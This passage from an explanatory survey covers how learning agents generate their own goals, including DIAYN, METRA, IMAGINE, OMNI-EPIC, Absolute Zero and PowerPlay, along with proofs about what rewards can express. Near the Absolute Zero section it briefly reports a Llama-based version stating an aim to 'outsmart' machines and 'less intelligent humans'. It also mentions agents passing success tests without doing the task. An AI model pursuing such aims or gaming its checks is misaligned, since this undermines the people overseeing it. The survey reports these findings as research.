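The true p(z|s) is impractical to compute, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) in its place. An imperfect estimate can only lower the average, so the result never overstates the mutual information:

I(Z;S) ≥ E[ log q(z|s) − log p(z) ].

The agent's reward in each state is the quantity inside the brackets:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25 = −0.105 + 1.386 = 1.28. The reward is highest, at 1.386, when that probability is 1. It is 0 when the probability is 0.25, which is no better than chance, and −0.92 when the probability is 0.1. DIAYN also rewards random actions. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if its states are well away from those of other skills.

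The label z serves as the goal description and the discriminator's score as the goal-achievement function. Colas and colleagues count such methods as complete autotelic algorithms because the agent learns its own reward function, although the papers that introduced them rarely mention goals. Nobody decides what skill 3 will be; it presumably starts as a chance difference in movement, which the discriminator learns to detect and the reward then magnifies.

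In simulation, a two-legged robot called half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths, but none of its skills took it in a straight line. The objective rewards only differences between skills. If an agent learns two skills on a square grid, dividing the squares between them into top and bottom halves scores the same as dividing them into left and right halves. The learned set can also lack some behaviours. When Eysenbach and colleagues had half cheetah imitate recorded movements by choosing its closest skill, it managed standing upright, a flip and a faceplant but not a handstand.

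DIAYN uses a fixed rule that draws every label equally often. An older method, Variational Intrinsic Control, lets the agent learn how often to draw each one, which left it with fewer goals in practice in a comparison on half cheetah. The agent increasingly drew the skills that were already the most diverse, so only those skills got the practice they needed to improve, and it soon used only a handful.

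### What the designer still fixes

These agents learn much of what Poppy's engineers had to write by hand, but their designers still make several choices:

| Choice | RIG and Skew-Fit | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Usually camera images | State variables from a simulator |
| Architecture | An autoencoder with a set number of latent numbers | A policy and a discriminator, with a set number of labels |
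| Measure of success | Distance between two codes | The discriminator's confidence in the right label |
| Objective | Reach sampled states; Skew-Fit also spreads goals evenly | Make the agent's states reveal its skill |
| Left to experience | Which scene each code stands for, and how common it is | What each label comes to mean |

Designers also often decide which parts of the state count. The simulated ant's state has 111 dimensions, so its skills could be distinguishable in ways unrelated to travel. For one navigation experiment, the researchers therefore restricted DIAYN's discriminator to the ant's centre of mass. The skills then became ways of moving around, and the ant did better on the task. Skew-Fit's ant, which explored a labyrinth, was given x-y positions as its goals. It was the only agent to make significant progress there, in a comparison with several other methods, including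 GoalGAN's method of generating goals. That is good evidence for Skew-Fit's way of choosing positions, but the researchers had decided that position matters.

### How many skills the objective can yield

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that a DIAYN agent will not, in general, find every useful skill, no matter how many labels it has.

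A policy can be described by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. With three states, this gives three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. The points that policies can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners. If a reward depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies for it is at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward. Ideally, an agent preparing for an unknown reward would therefore have a skill for each corner.

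Maximising mutual information puts every skill at a corner, so each skill is the best possible response to some reward. But it yields at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, while there can be up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. The limit exists because all skills in the optimal set must be equally far from their average, using an information-theoretic measure of distance. The average has |S| − 1 free coordinates and the shared distance adds one more unknown, so |S| skills are enough to determine both the average and the distance. Extra labels only produce duplicate skills. In one three-state example, the best set has just two skills.

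This result assumes that the corners are not arranged in an unusually regular way. It also ignores approximation errors and treats each skill as a separate policy, whereas real systems share one network among all skills. The bound hardly matters for a robot, because its body can be in so many states that |S| will far exceed any number of labels a designer would choose. But in real systems too, adding labels and training for longer won't necessarily fill the gaps.

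Eysenbach and colleagues also found, in the method's favour, that the average behaviour of the skills is the best starting point for adapting to the worst-case reward, provided that the agent adapts by a particular idealised procedure. They concede that this procedure is somewhat unrealistic.

### Skill discovery since METRA

Mutual information has another weakness. Four skills that hold four slightly different poses can earn the full 1.386 per step if the discriminator can tell the poses apart, and they earn nothing extra for going further. *METRA* (2023) changed the objective. Its agent learns a map φ that assigns a point to every state, and each skill z is a direction on that map. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

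r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart.

When the rewards are summed over a whole attempt, the intermediate points cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z, where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. If z has length 1, a skill that moves steadily away from its starting point for 100 steps can receive a total reward of up to 100, while one that stays near its starting point receives very little.

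METRA's limit on φ makes distance on the map reflect the number of steps between states. According to *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), two related methods use the same objective with other limits. LSD uses the straight-line distance between states, and CSD uses a distance that takes account of what the agent can control. The designer's choice of distance therefore influences which skills the agent learns. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports a related problem. When the system observes a robot's pose from the robot's own point of view, a movement that ends in the pose where it began earns a total reward of zero. With the time or the robot's position added to the state to avoid this, the agent concentrated on those additions and neglected meaningful movements.

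The objective is still used, for example in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026). Much of the change has been in how people steer it. *COLLIE* (2026) warns that spreading out uniformly can lead to unnecessary or even unsafe exploration, and describes methods that guide discovery with expert data, safety constraints or human values. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses large pretrained models as the guide. These methods deliberately reintroduce human preferences into a process designed to run without them.

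Researchers have also begun to build agents that discover skills while pursuing tasks. In earlier hierarchical experiments with METRA, the agent learned its skills first, and then a controller learned to combine them. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, a system that does both at once, so the tasks influence which skills it discovers. Its skills are closer to subgoals than to final goals.

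*Behavioural foundation models* extend the goal space furthest beyond a short list of skills. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that trains in a fixed environment without rewards and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for any of a broad family of reward functions, with no further learning or planning. Such a model learns how much time each policy will spend in each state. Suppose a policy will spend 3 steps at the door and 5 at the window, after discounting. A task that gives a reward of 1 per step at the door then has a value of 3 under that policy, and one that gives 2 per step at the window has a value of 10. The model can calculate these values for a new task without practising it. Forward-backward representations, a common design, cover a family of policies, each with its own vector z, and convert a reward function directly into the z of a suitable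 policy.

This approach now works on simulated humanoids and real humanoid robots. The system in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) can copy motions, reach target poses and maximise rewards, and *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same algorithm. Both use recordings of movement to keep the learned behaviour useful. These recordings need no task labels, but they still show the agent which movements people or other agents make.

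These agents have a much wider range of goals than DIAYN, but hardly any more control over which ones they pursue. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) describes a version in which training draws z uniformly from the surface of a sphere and the user specifies the task afterwards.

### Growing a hierarchy of goal spaces

The agents described so far search for variety within a single learned space. In *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?*, Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that this isn't enough, because outcomes that vary widely in one space may be nearly identical by another standard. For instance, a search in a space that mainly records size could find one shape in a hundred sizes. They propose *meta-diversity search*, which looks for both new ways of describing outcomes and varied outcomes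 under each description.

Their system, HOLMES, explores Lenia, a computer simulation in which simple local rules update a grid of cells and lifelike patterns can emerge. HOLMES sets the starting pattern and rule parameters, runs the simulation, and observes the result. In one loop, it chooses an existing goal space and a target pattern within it, then pursues the target much as the Poppy robot did, with simulation settings in place of motor settings. A slower loop changes the set of goal spaces. HOLMES starts with one autoencoder, whose codes form the first space. When the autoencoder stops getting better at rebuilding patterns, and enough patterns have accumulated, HOLMES freezes it and sorts the patterns into groups with a standard clustering algorithm. Each group gets a new autoencoder, which can reuse features from its parent while it learns differences that the parent missed. The new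 autoencoders can split in the same way, which produces a tree of goal spaces.

An earlier paper on the system, *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020), reports that HOLMES found many types of solitons, which are compact patterns that hold together as they develop. It found some that emit other patterns in fewer than 15,000 training steps, without guidance. The original Lenia paper had left open whether such lifeforms existed. Finding them is better evidence of discovery than a high diversity score in the system's own spaces, because people had asked the question before the search began.

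Etcheverry and colleagues later built a three-dimensional version that grows structures out of Minecraft blocks, though they used the game mostly to display the results. HOLMES goes further than RIG, which retrains a single autoencoder, because it can make distinctions that its first goal space lacked. The engineers still choose the kind of autoencoder, the test for when to split and the clustering algorithm. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that such choices greatly influence which patterns the search pursues. They also hold that no single kind of diversity is the interesting one. In the 2020 experiments, a simulated user supplied a preference, and very little feedback was enough to steer the search towards the patterns the user liked.

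## Goals written in language and program code

Suppose a robot arm has learned to follow three instructions: "push the red block", "push the green block" and "lift the red block". Nobody has asked it to lift the green block, but it already knows every word in that instruction. In a *compositional* language such as English, the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. An agent whose goals are camera images mostly aims for scenes like those it has seen, but one whose goals are sentences or programs can also aim for outcomes it has never seen, as long as it can describe them with familiar parts. To practise such a goal, the agent also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, which has often been harder than writing the goal down.

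### Recombining sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that makes up goals by recombining sentences. Its world, Playground, is a flat square that holds three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses, sofas and water. The agent can move around, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. It can also make plants grow, but only with water.

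The agent starts with no goals and no language. It learns both from a "social partner", a simple program that plays the part of a parent. The partner puts the objects needed for the agent's chosen goal into the scene and, after each attempt, describes what the agent achieved. The agent keeps these descriptions as goals. Playground has 256 achievable goals, but the partner never mentions 64 of them, including every goal that names a plant to grow. The researchers used these 64 to test how the agent handles sentences it has never heard.

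IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words:

1. It finds two known sentences that differ by one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion".
2. It treats the words that differ, "grasp" and "grow", as interchangeable.
3. It makes the same swap in other sentences, so "grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree".
4. It adds the result to its imagined goals, unless it already knows the sentence.

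From then on, the agent draws half of its goals from sentences it has heard and half from those it has imagined. Once it had heard all the partner's sentences, the swapping rule produced 136 new ones, including 56 of the 64 test goals. Because the rule takes no account of meaning, the rest included nonsense such as "go left right" and impossible goals such as "grow red lamp".

A neural network checks whether the agent has reached a goal. It learns from the partner's descriptions, treating sentences the partner used as correct descriptions of the final scene and known sentences the partner left out as incorrect. The network compares the goal with each object and outputs success if any object fits. Because it processes every object in the same way, what it learns about growing lions can carry over to trees.

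The plant-growing goals show why this judge matters. Nobody had told the agent that plants could grow, and when first tested on growing them, it brought them food as often as water, as it would for animals. But the judge had learned to recognise growth as getting bigger, and only water made plants bigger. Once the agent began to imagine and practise plant-growing goals, the judge rewarded only the attempts that used water, and the agent gradually switched to water.

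Agents that imagined goals succeeded in 76% of their attempts at the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that did not. They also explored more, and even brought supplies to furniture to try to make it grow. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll.

Making new sentences by stringing familiar words together at random did not improve success on the test goals. Imagination also did not help an agent whose policy processed the whole scene at once instead of handling each object in the same way. That agent succeeded about 15% of the time with imagination and 17% without. In a separate test, the judge was less reliable on new sentences than on familiar ones, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.64 compared with 0.98.

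The method can only rearrange words that the partner has used. The partner never says "flower", so the agent can't imagine a goal about flowers. Swapping one word for another never makes a sentence longer, so the agent can't get from "grow green tree" to "grow the green tree, then grasp the lion". The agent can hear 192 sentences and imagine another 136, so its support is at most 328 goals, which goes only a little beyond its own experience.

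### Games that people invent

People often set themselves goals with several stages and rules. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected such goals by asking people to invent games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. According to the 2024 preprint, each game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room, and include a scoring system. Participants could explore the room first, and could test and revise their games. The researchers excluded games that broke the rules or were unclear, and two that were too complicated to model, which left 98.

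They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language they had written. Every program specifies how to play and how to score, and some also cover how to set up the room or when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point for touching or catching it on the rebound. The program for this game checks that the events happen in the right order, which XLand's formulas could not do. An interpreter can run a program on a recording of someone playing and work out the score, so the program both describes the goal and serves as its goal-achievement function.

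The programs had a lot in common. The researchers counted 126 distinct structures in them, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for nearly half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues next built a system to write new games. It needed a way to tell good programs from bad ones, so they defined a *fitness function*,

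f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) is a list of 89 numbers that describe game g, and θ is a list of 89 weights. The function multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Some of the numbers measure the program's size or whether it contains redundant conditions. Others measure how well its parts fit together, or whether its conditions seem physically possible, judging by recordings of people playing in the room. To set the weights, the researchers made damaged copies of the human games by replacing random parts with randomly generated code. They then chose weights that gave the original games higher scores than the damaged ones.

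The search for new games used an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites. It keeps a table in which each cell stands for a combination of gameplay elements and holds the fittest game found so far with that combination. The method picks a game from the table, then randomly changes part of it or mixes in part of another game. The new game goes into the cell for its combination if that cell is empty or holds a less fit game. This keeps the table from filling up with slight variations on one good game.

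The researchers ended up with 2,000 programs, and exactly half of them scored higher than the median human game. Some were *matched*, meaning they shared a cell with a human game. Others were *unmatched*, because they combined elements in ways that none of the 98 human games did.

Davidson and colleagues recruited 100 raters to test whether people agreed with the fitness function. Each rater saw human, matched and unmatched games without knowing which was which, and rated them on seven five-point scales. This produced 892 evaluations. The table shows the differences estimated by a statistical model that allows for variation between raters and between games, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant.

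| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched | Matched minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.88* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* | 0.76* |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* | 1.20* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Helpful for learning to interact with the room | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Difficulty | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.01 |

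Raters did not reliably distinguish matched games from human ones on any scale. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, because raters often disagreed with each other and the uncertainty in the human-likeness result is compatible with a true difference of about 0.7. The matched games were not just copies of the human ones. In one cell, the human game was to build a tower from five blocks, and the generated game was to put three blocks on top of the same taller block.

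Unmatched games did worse on four of the seven scales, and raters did not find them more creative. In one of them, the player is supposed to stack blocks and throw golf balls into a bin, but loses four points for every ball that lands there. The fitness function did not detect problems like this very well. The three unmatched games printed in the paper had fitness scores between 35.9 and 36.9, close to the 36.2 to 37.3 of the three human games printed alongside the matched ones.

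So the programming language could express new combinations and the search could find them, but the fitness function poorly predicted which ones were worth playing. One explanation is that it had learned from only 98 examples, none of them close to these combinations. Another is that people had left those cells empty because such combinations rarely make good games. In one test, Davidson and colleagues trained the function on only some of the human games, and it still worked in the regions they had held out. This gives some support to the second explanation, since the held-out regions did contain human games. But they also found signs that the function was fitting the details of its examples too closely, so the first explanation can't be ruled out.

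Raters found games with higher fitness scores more fun and more human-like, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the fitness function gives its highest scores to the most typical games in the collection.

This study shows how a system might generate goals, but no agent practised the games it wrote, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would learn from them. It is also unclear how to write some human goals, such as doing well in school, as programs. A follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), extended the approach to objectives that people invent in a physics game.

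### Writing the task and the test

Davidson and colleagues designed their programming language around the games that people had described. A language model can instead write goals in an ordinary programming language, and it has been trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting. The system OMNI used a language model to pick tasks that were both learnable and interesting, but only from a narrow range of environments. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), had the model write the environments too.

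They judge interestingness because learning progress alone can't identify interesting goals in a very large goal space. An agent can learn from kicking a ball into a goal, then into a goal slightly to the left, and then into one slightly further left. If it considered only its own progress, it could practise such variations for a very long time.

OMNI-EPIC starts with an archive of three task descriptions and repeats these steps:

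1. A language model reads a handful of similar tasks from the archive, including failures, and describes a new task in English.
2. A language model turns the description into Python code. The code defines the simulated world, a reward function, the conditions for ending an attempt, and a test for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.
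4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, usually starting from a policy that has already mastered a similar one.
5. The success test decides whether the agent has learned the task. If it has not, the language model revises the code and the agent tries again, up to a set limit.
6. The task goes into the archive as a success or a failure.

The success test is separate from the reward function because the test checks whether the agent has done the task, while the reward function is used to train it. For a task such as running forward, the test might check whether the robot has passed a certain point. The reward function might give reward for speed at every moment and for a natural running motion, because an agent learns faster with frequent feedback. Because the agent never trains on the success test, it is less likely to find a way to pass the test without doing the task.

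Faldor and colleagues tried the system with a simulated R2-D2 robot that could drive, turn and jump. In a long run of 200 rounds, they skipped the training and assumed that the robot would master every task, so they could see many more tasks than they could have trained on. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the system soon wrote tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. Versions without the archive or without the judgements of interestingness produced less varied tasks.

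They also ran five shorter experiments with real training. In the one they describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. Earlier results influenced later tasks. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and one with moving segments, the system wrote a task that combined the two, which the robot also learned. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks involved no pushing.

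This goes further than IMAGINE's word swaps because the language model can add new objects, rules and scoring methods. Its success tests are a weak point. In a study with 50 people, the test results matched people's judgements of whether the robot had succeeded only 72.7% of the time. Wrong results also affect later rounds, since the system uses its record of successes and failures to write new tasks and choose where training starts.

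Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Python can in principle express any computable environment, but their system writes code for only one physics simulator. They trained a separate policy for each task and offer no evidence that what the robot learned carries over to tasks in general. They also cannot rule out that the language model reproduced environments from its training data, although they searched online and did not find the same ones. They expect that longer runs could keep producing new tasks forever, but their resources limited them to runs far too short to show this.

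### Models that set their own exercises

Language models have also begun to write tasks for themselves. Reasoning models often learn from large collections of problems with known answers, which take people a lot of work to prepare. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) replaced these with problems that the model makes up during training. The same model writes problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver, and it learns from both roles.

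Every problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. There are three kinds of task:

- *Deduction* gives the solver the program and the input, and asks for the output, 7.
- *Abduction* gives it the program and the output, and asks for an input that produces 7.
- *Induction* gives it several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

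For the first two kinds, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description. A Python interpreter then runs the program to get the output, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. The system throws out programs that crash or return nothing, that use certain risky software packages, or that give different results when run twice.

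The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each problem several times and calculates s, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward for a valid problem is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

If the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875. The reward is 0.5 for four successes, 0.125 for seven, and zero for none or all eight. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours problems of moderate difficulty.

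They also describe the model as choosing tasks that maximise its learning progress, but the reward measures only how hard a problem currently is. Practice may not change the success rate, as with the arm whose table someone keeps bumping. If the solver can only guess a remainder after division by eight, it will be right about one time in eight, and the proposer will keep receiving a reward of about 0.875 for that problem.

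Training on these problems raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on a set of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model at the time, trained on 57,000 problems prepared by people, scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though the training problems were all coding problems. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

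The name "Absolute Zero" refers to the absence of human-written problems in this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, which may explain much of its skill at writing problems. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and simply prompted it, the average score of another 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Leaving out the examples of past problems that the proposer normally sees lowered the score more, to 43.8. In this experiment, showing the model its past problems and asking for something different mattered more than teaching it which problems to write.

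Zhao and colleagues write that the learner generates its tasks and goals entirely by itself. This is true of their content, since there is no limit to the programs it could write, but people chose their form. Every goal is to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. The learner can't set the goal of finding the shortest program that does a job, because the system checks only whether the outputs match. It can't set a task about chance events, because the system rejects programs with random results. It also can't set a task with no computable answer, such as writing a good story. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future versions could let the learner learn how to turn its proposals into tasks, which would give it some control over their form.

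They also found that a version based on the Llama 3.1 model sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" both machines and "less intelligent humans". They conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### Wider tasks and different rewards

Researchers have since made the format less strict. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, which proposes tasks based on what is on a computer screen, and AgentSynth, which joins short computer tasks into longer ones. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer first tries out actions in an environment, then builds a task with several steps and records checkpoints, so the solver gets credit for completing part of the task.

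Explorer-Zero's proposer can write goals that involve sequences of actions with lasting effects, which Absolute Zero's proposer could not. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, a model trained on Explorer-Zero's tasks scored 59.67, close to the 62.65 of one trained on tasks written by people. But each task still needs checkpoints that the environment can verify, so the proposer cannot set a goal whose success only a person could judge.

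Other work changes what the proposer is rewarded for. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares several schemes. Self-Questioning Language Models, like GoalGAN, aim for problems of medium difficulty. SPICE has the proposer write questions from existing documents and rewards it when the solver's answers vary by an amount that indicates suitable difficulty. The documents also supply the correct answers, so the questions can cover things that no program can compute. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the proposer's reward from a "data gate", a rule that decides which of its problems the solver trains on. The proposer can earn a reward for a problem that never becomes a goal for the solver.

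Two equally hard problems may not be equally useful, and none of the rewards based on difficulty account for this. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates how practice on a problem would change the solver, and rewards the proposer when that change points in the same direction as the change that practice on a small set of reference problems would produce. In coding experiments, this raised average accuracy over Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The improvement came from making the proposer less independent, because the reference problems come from outside the system and represent the abilities its designers want.

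## What a fully expressive goal language can and cannot supply

Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem and the block-moving arm's six numbers both exclude some goals because of how the designer chose to represent goals.

One way to close such gaps is to give the agent an *expressively complete* language, which can state every goal in some very wide class, usually every goal whose success a computer program could check. Ordinary programming languages are the obvious candidates. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) calls programs "universal representations" and notes that people have used code to lay out computer chips and instruct 3-D printers. An agent with such a language can state any checkable goal that a critic says it can't have. The designer has withheld no checkable goal, so the agent seems as free to form goals as any designer could make it.

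This argument is right about the goal space, but it does not show which goals the agent will ever come up with. What "every checkable goal" includes also depends on how the checking works.

### Darwin completeness

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, made a similar case for learning environments. POET, which he helped build, invents obstacle courses for a simulated robot by changing numbers such as the width of a gap or the height of a tree stump. However long it runs, it can't produce a door, a tyre swing or a game of chess. Clune calls an encoding *Darwin complete* if it can create any possible learning environment. The name echoes "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation. The idea also covers goals when the code that builds an environment defines success in it, as OMNI-EPIC's does.

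Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC is not yet Darwin complete, mainly because it is tied to one simulator. They would fix this by letting it write any code, including code that installs or modifies other simulators or builds a new one. They add that this would take smarter language models.

*SIMA 2* (2025) makes the bolder claim that Genie, a neural network that generates the next moment of a virtual world in response to an agent's action, realised Clune's goal of a universal world model. An agent that practised inside Genie 3 improved on nearly all its training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The paper calls this a preliminary example, and improvement on one set of tasks can't show that Genie 3 can produce every possible environment.

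A generator with a complete encoding also needs an objective to guide what it produces. Clune proposed a generator that could in theory produce any kind of data. In the experiments he describes, researchers trained it to teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. It produced images that people would not recognise as digits, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones. The researchers had chosen the task but left the form of the images to the generator. Clune says he does not know what should reward a generator that has no such task.

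### Goals that a reward cannot express

A goal also needs a score, and the form of the score limits which goals an agent can pursue. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

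Here is a version of one of their examples. A robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, whatever it does. In each room it presses either a left or a right button. Its task is to use a different button in each room, and it doesn't matter which button goes with which room. Write k_L for the total reward it collects in the kitchen if it always presses left there, and define k_R, h_L and h_R in the same way. The two acceptable policies earn k_L + h_R and k_R + h_L. The two unacceptable ones, which use the same button in both rooms, earn k_L + h_L and k_R + h_R. But

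(k_L + h_R) + (k_R + h_L) = (k_L + h_L) + (k_R + h_R).

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards expresses the task.

Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the robot's position. Such tasks aren't confined to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. That could be a problem for an agent that carries its goals from one environment to another.

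In one counterexample, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the robot never enters, and it's hard to see why anyone would care about that difference. The button task is more serious, but it is easily fixed by having the state also record the last button pressed, so that the robot can earn a reward whenever it switches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the proofs concern rewards defined on the same states that suffice to predict what the environment will do, and those states can leave out information needed to state a goal.

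Using several rewards at once also helps. In the button task, one reward could count left presses and another right presses, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals reached a suitable minimum. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that for any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), some combination of rewards can pick out that set.

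In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formats for specifying objectives and worked out, for each pair, whether either can express everything the other can. Five of the formats can each express something that the other four can't. One of these is linear temporal logic, whose formulas can require one event to happen before another. But a formula is either true or false of an attempt, so in a world without chance it can't rank three policies as best, middling and worst. Average reward over unlimited time can rank them, but it ignores anything that happens only at the start. Only a direct ranking of all possible policies can express every objective, and it does so by definition. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formats are impractical to optimise in general, although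 they did not study this systematically.

Even a program that scores a whole attempt can't capture every goal. Suppose the block-moving arm should get the red block into a corner in at least half of its attempts, and doing better than that has no extra value. Let p be the probability of success, c the score for a success and d the score for a failure. The average score is

pc + (1 − p)d.

If c is greater than d, the agent gains by raising p from 0.5 to 0.9, although both values satisfy the goal equally well. If c equals d, the agent has no reason to raise p from 0.1 to 0.5 either. Subramani and colleagues prove that threshold goals like this need a rule that applies to the average itself. So an expressively complete language is complete only for goals of a certain form, and the designer usually chooses that form.

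### PowerPlay and what a record can contain

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a framework for agents that keep inventing problems they can't yet solve. While the agent works on a task, the system records its sensor inputs, rewards, internal states and actions in a *trace*. Goals don't have to be Markov, because a program J checks the whole trace to determine whether the agent has solved the task. In the most general version, J can test for any computable property of the trace, so the goal space includes every goal that can be defined this way.

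J can use only what is in the trace. If an arm has a camera but no temperature sensor, no program can distinguish a warm block from a cold one that looks the same, even though "pick up the warm block" is easy to say in English. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an arm has to reach a target without "measurably" bumping into an obstacle, so a bump that leaves no sign in the trace would not count.

This problem is easy to overlook in simulations, where a success test can read an object's exact position from the simulator. Faldor and colleagues first considered having models that interpret images judge whether the robot had succeeded, but the models weren't accurate enough in preliminary trials, so they used success tests written in code. A robot in a real kitchen can't read positions from a simulator, so it can practise a goal only if its sensors can detect the difference between success and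 failure.

### The search order picks the goal

PowerPlay looks for a new task and a way to solve it at the same time:

1. A search procedure picks a candidate program.
2. The program writes a task and a modified version of the agent's problem solver.
3. It tries to show that the old solver can't do the task, and that the new solver can do both this task and all the earlier ones.
4. The first candidate that manages this determines the next task and the next solver, and the search starts again.

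Schmidhuber describes PowerPlay as searching for the simplest problem that the solver can't yet solve. "Simplest" here means fastest to find, counting the time to invent the problem, solve it and check that the solver hasn't lost any earlier skill.

In one implementation, each round has a time budget T, and a program of L bits can run for T × 2^−L steps. If no program succeeds, T doubles. Suppose program A is 10 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, while program B is 20 bits long and needs only 10. When T reaches 2²⁰, about a million, A can run for 1,024 steps, which is enough. B would not get enough steps until T reached 2²⁴, about 17 million. A's task therefore becomes the agent's next goal, even though B would run a hundred times faster.

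Suppose the designer had instead used a programming language in which B took only 12 bits. B would succeed at T = 2¹⁶, long before A, and the agent would have a different goal, even though both languages can express both tasks. Schmidhuber acknowledges that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on the tasks, solvers and programs it allows and on how it searches the programs.

The agent's past also affects which goal comes next. A task it can already do no longer counts as new, and later programs can reuse code from earlier ones, which makes some tasks quicker to find. But the designer supplies the search rule that turns this history into a goal.

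*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) shows how much the encoding of tasks can affect what a system works on. In the first experiment, a small neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1, and most new tasks were to change the label of one point without disturbing earlier labels. The researchers restarted the random-number generator from the same seed for every search, so candidates always came up in the same order. They also gave the task "simplify the network" the shortest possible code, a single 0. As a result, the system spent about half its search time on simplification. At first the network separated the labels with a straight line, but as it learned more, its new tasks required increasingly complicated boundaries.

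In a second experiment, a network moved a small viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. Each of its goals was to stop in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary computer, it invented 67 new sequences of movements. The network could in principle represent essentially any computable task, but in practice it came up with ways of moving a window over a picture.

### Expressible and reachable goals

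A goal is *expressible* if it can be stated in the language. Here, a goal is *reachable* if the agent is likely to come up with it in the time available, whether or not the agent could achieve it.

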